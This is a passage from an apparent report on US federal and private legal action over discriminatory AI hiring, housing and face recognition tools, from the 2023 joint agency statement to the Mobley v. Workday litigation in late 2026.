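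The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. It also alleged that Rite Aid had never asked its two vendors how extensively they had tested the technology for accuracy. The EEOC had told employers in May to ask a similar question about vendors, but the FTC was enforcing its own law against unfair business practices and an earlier data security order against Rite Aid.

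The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and have third parties do the same. If it later used another biometric security system, it would have to tell customers and investigate their complaints. A federal court entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. Unlike the Everalbum and WW International cases, this one combined an order to delete algorithms with a complaint about unequal error rates.

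It is unclear whether the FTC's investigation began before April 2023. According to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023), Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation started. The FTC could therefore have opened the investigation at any time from about 2020. It announced no role for the other three agencies.

The SafeRent case was a private lawsuit that tenants' lawyers filed on 25 May 2022. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the case in January 2023, jointly with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which was not one of the four agencies. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent had argued that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision. The judge rejected that argument in July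 2023.

SafeRent later agreed to pay $2.275 million, and the judge gave final approval on 20 November 2024, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* by Cohen Milstein, the tenants' law firm. For five years, SafeRent must make its customers certify that an applicant does not hold a publicly funded housing voucher before they request a score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). This addresses the applicants' complaint that the software ignored their vouchers, which on average covered over 73% of the rent. The settlement is weaker as a precedent because, under the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), it is not an admission of liability, and the two groups it benefits are made up of voucher holders who sought housing in Massachusetts.

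The joint statement therefore cannot have caused the iTutorGroup lawsuit or the Justice Department's filing in SafeRent. It might have encouraged the FTC to pursue Rite Aid, but no source says so.

### The civil rights groups' letter of January 2024

On 25 January 2024 six groups wrote to Burrows asking the EEOC to go further. They were the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Governing for Impact, the National Women's Law Center, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, and Upturn. The ACLU's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (2024) praised the agency's recent work, including iTutorGroup, and then set out what the groups wanted that year:

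- fact sheets telling workers about their rights when employers use automated decisions or electronic surveillance;
- more detailed guidance or rules for employers, with a vote of the full commission behind them;
- guidance on software that monitors and manages workers;
- guidance on when vendors are themselves liable.

The groups' second request was for guidance approved by a vote of the EEOC's commissioners, because the technical assistance documents had been issued without one. They argued that courts would be more likely to adopt a reading of the law that the commissioners had voted for, and that employers would then have a stronger reason to follow it. They wanted the guidance to cover how often employers should retest a tool and how to tell whether a less discriminatory alternative is equally valid.

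The case for guidance on monitoring software was that the software often flags behavior that differs from the norm. It may count extra breaks as idle time, even though a worker who is pregnant or has a disability may be legally entitled to them. An accent or a physical disability could cause similar errors.

Over the following years, the groups wanted the EEOC to conduct technical studies of hiring tools and to make employers record how they respond to requests for accommodation. They also wanted commissioners to file charges themselves instead of waiting for workers to complain. Samuels had the power to do this, but charges are confidential, so the public record does not show whether she or any colleague filed one over hiring software.

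No direct reply from the EEOC is known, but some of its later work matched the groups' requests. Epstein Becker & Green's *AI Resume Screening Tool Developer Is Subject to Federal Anti-Discrimination Laws* reports that on 9 April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief in Mobley v. Workday, a private lawsuit over hiring software, arguing that Title VII could cover a vendor as an employment agency or as an employer's agent. The groups had asked for general guidance, but the brief addressed one case. By January 2025 the EEOC (2025) also listed on its website a fact sheet about wearable devices at work, which covered part of what the groups wanted on monitoring. It is unknown whether the letter prompted either step.

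### The expanded statement of 4 April 2024

Ten weeks after the letter, the agencies reissued their statement, this time signed by ten officials from nine agencies. The original four signed again, joined by officials from HUD and the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, and Labor. The tenth was Brian Boynton, head of the Justice Department's Civil Division, which gave that department two signatories. Burrows, not Samuels, again signed for the EEOC.

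The central claim, the pledge and the note denying any legal effect were essentially unchanged. Most of the additions described work by individual agencies. The CFPB had told lenders in a second circular to give accurate and specific reasons when they reject an applicant, and had joined five other regulators in proposing a rule on automated home valuations. The Labor Department had begun requiring federal contractors under review to hand over documents that could reveal discrimination by AI in recruitment, screening and hiring. This let the department find biased tools without waiting for a complaint, though only among contractors.

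The EEOC's paragraph now also cited the May 2023 document. Both documents it cited were technical assistance, issued without the commission vote that the civil rights groups had asked for. By then a partisan deadlock no longer explained why there had been no vote. The paragraph still mentioned "enforcement activities" without naming a case, although the EEOC had announced the iTutorGroup settlement seven months earlier.

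The text contains a little evidence of joint work. It links to a May 2023 case in which the FTC and the Justice Department, two of the original four agencies, charged Amazon with violating a children's privacy law by keeping recordings from its Alexa voice assistant. The case did not concern discrimination. The Civil Rights Division had also brought together the heads of civil rights offices and senior officials from several agencies to discuss AI. The officials attributed this meeting to President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, so it is better evidence of the order's influence than of the 2023 statement's.

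### Samuels's keynote and the RIVMAN checklist

A week later, on 11 April, Samuels gave the keynote at a conference in New York held by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers. The firm published a summary, *EEOC VC Samuels’ Keynote at Workplace Horizons Addresses PWFA, AI, Muldrow*. She was speaking for herself except where she explained official EEOC policy. The summary does not show which parts of her advice on AI were official policy, and its wording may be the firm's.

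Samuels warned that hiring tools are only as good as the data employers use to train them. She offered a checklist with the acronym RIVMAN, for record keeping, impact, validity, multiple models, accountability and notice. She presented it as a general guide that was not necessarily complete. The checklist created no new duties. Each item is based on a legal duty, though some go beyond what the law requires.

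On record keeping, Samuels advised employers to monitor the training of their AI closely enough to find and correct problems. EEOC regulations require employers to preserve many of the personnel records they make, and the 2023 plan had made failures to keep required records an enforcement priority. This duty is narrower than her advice; the ACLU and its partners noted, for instance, that employers had to preserve requests for accommodation but did not have to record their responses.

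Assessing impact means finding out how a selection tool affects different groups. This is the first step of a disparate impact case and the subject of the May 2023 document. The law does not directly require employers to run this calculation, but an employer that skips it may not learn of a violation until a rejected applicant's lawyer raises it.

Validity corresponds to the second step, the employer's defense that the tool is job related. Measuring general ability may not be enough to support that defense. In its May 2023 document, the EEOC described the standard as whether the procedure evaluates skills "as related to the particular job in question".

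The fourth item, multiple models, reflects the third step, the less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a delivery company choosing between two tools for hiring dispatchers tries both on the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Each tool passes 800 people, of whom 640 turn out to be good dispatchers, so the two are equally valid by this measure. Tool A passes 500 men and 300 women, while Tool B passes 420 men and 380 women.

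Tool A's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, and its gap of 20 percentage points is about nine standard errors, so a worker could easily prove a disparate impact. The company might then justify the tool by showing that it finds good dispatchers. But the worker could answer that Tool B finds just as many and passes 80 more women. If the company refused to adopt Tool B, it would probably lose. A disparate impact would also be harder to prove against Tool B. Its ratio is 0.38 / 0.42 ≈ 0.90, and its gap of 4 points is about 1.8 standard errors, just under the two that courts often look for.

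The company should make this choice before it uses either tool on real applicants. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), which the EEOC cited in a footnote to the May 2023 document, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out promotion exam results because of the racial makeup of those who passed. An employer that discards results for such a reason needs strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

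The checklist is less helpful if the tools are not equally valid. Jackson Lewis advises employers to select the models with the least disparate impact "or the most valid results". If Tool A found 660 good dispatchers and Tool B found 620, the first criterion would favor Tool B and the second would favor Tool A. The EEOC's document refers to alternatives that are "comparably as effective" but sets no limit on the difference in effectiveness. The civil rights groups had asked for guidance on this point.

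Samuels used "accountability" to mean that a vendor and the employer using its tool may both be responsible for discrimination. Employer responsibility was already EEOC policy under the May 2023 document. Vendor responsibility was less certain because it depended on whether courts would accept the argument in the EEOC's Mobley brief, which the agency had filed two days before the keynote.

The last item, notice, has the least direct legal basis. Samuels advised employers to tell applicants and employees about the AI tools they would face, as she had in February 2023. The ACLU and its partners acknowledged that no law explicitly required this. They argued that the Americans with Disabilities Act requires it indirectly, because a person cannot ask for an accommodation on a test without knowing what the test involves. Samuels gave the same reason. An applicant who stutters, for example, needs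 to know in advance that software will score the rhythm of her speech. The argument is much weaker for an applicant who needs no accommodation, such as a man who suspects that résumé-screening software scored him lower because of his race.

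## Samuels's dismissal and the fate of the pledge, 2025 and 2026

President Trump dismissed Samuels and Burrows in January 2025, soon after he returned to office. No earlier president had removed an EEOC commissioner before the end of a term, according to Olson and Savage (2026) in *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit*. They write that the dismissals ended the commission's Democratic majority and so removed a major obstacle to Trump's civil rights agenda, but they do not give the White House's reason. The dismissals also left the EEOC without the three members it needs for a quorum until the Senate confirmed a new Republican commissioner, Brittany Panuccio.

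### Samuels's lawsuit

Samuels sued to challenge her removal. Title VII gives commissioners five-year terms but has no clause limiting the grounds on which a president may fire them, so she had to argue from the purpose of the terms. She said Congress had staggered them to ensure "continuity, stability and insulation from political pressure".

The Supreme Court undercut this argument in Trump v. Slaughter, about a week before she gave up the suit. The case concerned a member of the FTC, and the FTC's statute expressly allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court nevertheless upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, except at the Federal Reserve. It overruled Humphrey's Executor v. United States, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to set such limits. Samuels's argument relied on an implied limit, which could hardly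 protect her after the Court had rejected an express one.

On 6 July 2026 Samuels dropped the suit, saying that the ruling "leaves me without a viable path forward". Her term was due to end that year, so she could not have regained much of it.

### Removed pages and withdrawn guidance

On 27 January 2025 the EEOC removed several AI documents from its website, Cullen (2025) reported the next day in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*. Trump had just ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies, and the Labor Department also removed material. Seyfarth Shaw places the EEOC's removals after a presidential order on disparate impact in April 2025, but Cullen's article predates that order, so at least some of them came earlier. The removed documents included the disability guidance of May 2022, the Title VII document of May 2023 and the fact sheet on wearable devices.

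More than a year later, they were still missing. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) describes a check of the EEOC's site on 21 March 2026. The agency's main AI page, which had also carried the joint statement, returned an error. A page on AI and disability was still online but held little more than broken links and a video. The EEOC's general fact sheet on employment tests, which applies whether or not a test uses AI, was still available.

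Removing a document from a website is legally different from withdrawing it, which means formally giving up the position it took. The CFPB withdrew its circular on lenders' complex models in May 2025. Lenders must still by statute give rejected applicants specific reasons, but they can no longer treat the circular as the bureau's interpretation of that duty. The EEOC appears only to have removed the joint statement from its website, and no formal withdrawal by the four agencies is known. An archived copy of the EEOC's page (CFPB, Justice Department, EEOC and FTC, 2025) preserves the text but has no official standing.

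The difference matters little to employers because neither the statement nor the EEOC's guidance created any duties. The removals may matter more to any vendors that test only for what official guidelines mention, since they now have less reason to test.

Olson (2026) reports in *Trump nominates Justice Department official to an EEOC seat* that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost many of its career lawyers and turned to investigating employers and schools over diversity and transgender policies. The FTC's five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition predates the change of administration and has more than two years left under its original terms. But after Slaughter, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will.

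### Executive Order 14281 and the closed charges

On 23 April 2025, nearly two years after the joint statement, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". He told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules, which can be violated without a discriminatory motive. According to Seyfarth Shaw, for the EEOC this meant dropping lawsuits, withdrawing briefs, ending investigations and reopening settlements that relied on disparate impact. Disparate impact remained part of Title VII because a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

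Andrea Lucas, by then the EEOC's acting chair, said in May that the agency would "fully and robustly comply". The agency also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists, who would calculate whether a gap in selection rates was larger than chance could explain.

On 15 September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close every investigation based on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers whose charges rested only on that theory received a right-to-sue letter, which allowed them to take their Title VII claims to court. But they lost an investigation that might have obtained the employer's records for them. This is a serious loss for an applicant who suspects that hiring software discriminates, because without those records she cannot see how often other applicants passed.

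A former Amazon delivery driver challenged the policy in Cross v. EEOC, filed on 20 October 2025. She said that the company's strict delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks and that this hurt women more than men. The EEOC had closed her charge under the September memorandum. She sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law, and argued that Congress requires the EEOC to investigate such charges and try to settle them. Seyfarth Shaw thought a suit by a single worker was unlikely to change priorities that came from the president.

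The EEOC made the change more formal on 4 June 2026 by issuing a national enforcement plan that prioritized intentional discrimination over disparate impact, according to National Law Review. The 2024 to 2028 plan, which Samuels had helped approve, had covered both in its entries on hiring software.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

Five days later the Justice Department went further in an opinion addressed to Lucas. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact had been unconstitutional.

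The administration argued that if a company can be liable for unequal results whatever its intentions, it can protect itself by hiring according to race until the results are equal. The government would then be pushing employers into the discrimination that the law forbids. The Justice Department quoted Trump's order, which described disparate impact as creating "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups fare differently. To avoid the constitutional problem, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) read the law as covering only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

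This reading would change each step of a disparate impact case:

- The worker must prove that a specific practice caused the gap between groups.
- The employer need show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The worker must also offer evidence of an equally effective alternative that causes a smaller gap. On the usual reading, she needs this only if the employer has first justified its practice.

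The effect on hiring software could be large. The invented delivery company had a choice between two equally accurate tools for hiring dispatchers and kept the one that passed 80 fewer women. It would probably lose on the usual reading but probably win on the Office's, because only practices "with no plausible job-relatedness" could make it liable, and a tool that finds good dispatchers is plainly related to the job. The same reasoning would protect many models that predict performance for reasons nobody understands. Samuels had raised the question of statistical correlations in January 2023, and the Office came close to accepting that one is enough.

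The Office also concluded that the Uniform Guidelines of 1978 were unlawful. It called their process for validating tests "incomprehensible" and said the process went far beyond what Title VII requires, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, evidently the Uniform Guidelines. Rescinding them would also remove the four-fifths rule from federal regulations. Samuels and Burrows had both criticized employers' reliance on the rule, but they wanted employers to do more testing than it required.

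### Replies to the opinion

On 1 July 2026 Burrows, former chair Jenny Yang and other members of EEO Leaders, a group of former officials, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. The former officials argued that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, because the 1964 text prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also said the Justice Department offered no evidence that the law pushes employers to make decisions based on race.

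They also disputed the department's use of precedent. It relied heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo opinion in Ricci v. DeStefano, the promotion exam case. The majority had already dealt with the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination through its strong-evidence requirement. The department's other main authority, Louisiana v. Callais, was about drawing congressional districts by race.

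The former officials called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers. They thought the opinion would encourage employers to use screening tools that nobody had validated for the job.

The critics have the stronger argument about the statute. Under the wording Congress adopted in 1991, an employer must demonstrate that a practice is job related for the position in question, and a presumption in the employer's favor reverses that burden. The National Women's Law Center (2026), in its guide to the opinion, gives the example that an employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts who will do the job well. An employer that could show such a link already had a defense, although Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance".

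The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss because the Supreme Court has never decided whether Title VII's disparate impact rules violate equal protection. Until it does, the opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Husch Blackwell, which advises employers, told them not to abandon validated hiring criteria in response to the opinion.

### What the EEOC still enforces

Panuccio gave the current commission's clearest statement on AI in March 2026, at an online conference for retailers' lawyers. She said the EEOC had instructions to "deprioritize" broad claims that AI has a disparate impact and to focus on specific cases of discrimination, according to NRF (2026), the retail trade association that held the event. Disparate treatment "remains unlawful", she said, and the agency "continues to vigorously enforce" the law in cases involving AI. She added that she was "personally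 invested" in keeping AI from becoming a barrier to applicants because of a protected trait.

The settlement she gave as an example matches the iTutorGroup case, which the EEOC filed and settled while Burrows was chair. The example shows what the agency can still pursue, but not that the new leadership has brought such a case. Panuccio also mentioned claims about AI that could not accommodate applicants who had disabilities or could not speak English. AI was not among the priorities Lucas had announced, which included discrimination resulting from diversity programs and bias against American workers.

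The EEOC can still act against a company that programs software to reject people over 55 or refuses to accommodate a disabled applicant. It no longer pursues cases where a model trained on past decisions passes far fewer Black applicants without anyone intending it. Pauline Kim and the other witnesses in January 2023 were mostly concerned with this second kind of case.

State law covers part of the gap. Since October 2025 California has applied disparate impact to automated hiring decisions and treated vendors as employers' agents, and Illinois has prohibited AI with a discriminatory effect since January 2026, according to National Law Review. But Texas requires proof of intent. Trump has signed orders seeking to override state AI laws, and the Justice Department was setting up a task force to challenge those laws. Nathaniel Glasser, an employers' lawyer who spoke alongside Panuccio, doubted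 that an executive order alone could override them.

A law may also achieve little if the agency enforcing it waits for complaints. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and its enforcement agency received two complaints in two years. State auditors then looked at 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.

### Mobley v. Workday

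Now that the EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, private lawsuits are the main federal way to test whether the old statutes apply to hiring software. Seyfarth Shaw doubted that private lawyers would fill the gap, since large hiring cases are expensive and the victims are hard to identify. The most important exception is Mobley v. Workday, which began in 2023.

Derek Mobley had applied without success for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that ran on Workday's software. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He had to show that the statutes could cover a vendor that was not going to employ him, so he argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him in April 2024 that cited its own AI guidance, and it later deleted that guidance (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI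 Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue. According to the law firm Akin, the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had handed the company their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation in the software mattered to this conclusion. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, the possibility Lucas had raised at the 2023 hearing. Plausibility is a low standard, so Mobley had won only the right to try to prove his claim. Only the disparate impact part of the case remained, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

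On 16 May 2025, three weeks after Trump's order, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, which people must opt into, unlike a class action. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that she did so even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies, which may have used the software in different ways. She found that Workday's use of its AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was enough of a common policy at that stage. Workday had disclosed that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software, so a huge number of people could be eligible, and more than 15,000 have joined.

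Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. The company cited Congress's failed attempt to amend the law to cover applicants as evidence that the law did not already cover them. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive, though she dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the press had made too much of the order and summed up its effect as "not much, carry on". That fairly describes the case's progress, but a ruling for Workday on this point would have ended the collective action.

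In June Lin let most of the dismissed claims proceed, including the California claims and the disability claim of a woman who had survived cancer and has asthma. The woman now alleged that the software had screened her out because of patterns related to medical leave and treatment. Lin dismissed a race-based disparate impact claim and a claim that treated Workday as an employer because it uses the same tools in its own hiring, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

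The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments:

- The case concerns three features, built by two companies on different data, which each customer turns on and configures for itself.
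- Recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- For most of the people who joined, there is "no evidence" that the AI features scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday and others handed over contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

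The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. The applicants' descriptions therefore cannot show whether the features changed anyone's chances. Comparing rejection rates by age could show this, but it would require the missing data. The third argument is stronger as law, though applicants can hardly supply such evidence themselves. Lin has not ruled on either request and has set a hearing for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

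### Samuels and the commission since 2025

Samuels is now vice president of EEO Leaders. EEO Leaders' rebuttal to the Justice Department sets out the group's view of AI and disparate impact, but Husch Blackwell's account names Burrows and Yang but not Samuels, so it is not evidence of anything she said.

Samuels's most detailed recent statement is about federal workers and does not discuss AI. In *The Trump Administration Continues to Attack the Rights of Federal Workers*, published in September 2026, Samuels and Feldblum (2026) objected to an EEOC proposal to change how government employees complain of discrimination. Chai Feldblum, also a former commissioner, is the group's president. The proposal would end class complaints, the counseling stage, and the right to a hearing before an EEOC judge, and the EEOC would decide who gets a hearing. Samuels and Feldblum said this would leave more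 workers dependent on the agency accused of discrimination.

In November 2026 the EEOC had three members: Lucas (now its chair), Panuccio, and the Democrat Kalpana Kotagal, whose term ends in 2027. That month Trump nominated Matt Zandi, chief of staff of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, to Samuels's old seat, for a term ending on 1 July 2031. He has not nominated anyone to replace Burrows. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and their leading senators have vowed not to confirm any of his nominees to the commission, according to Olson.
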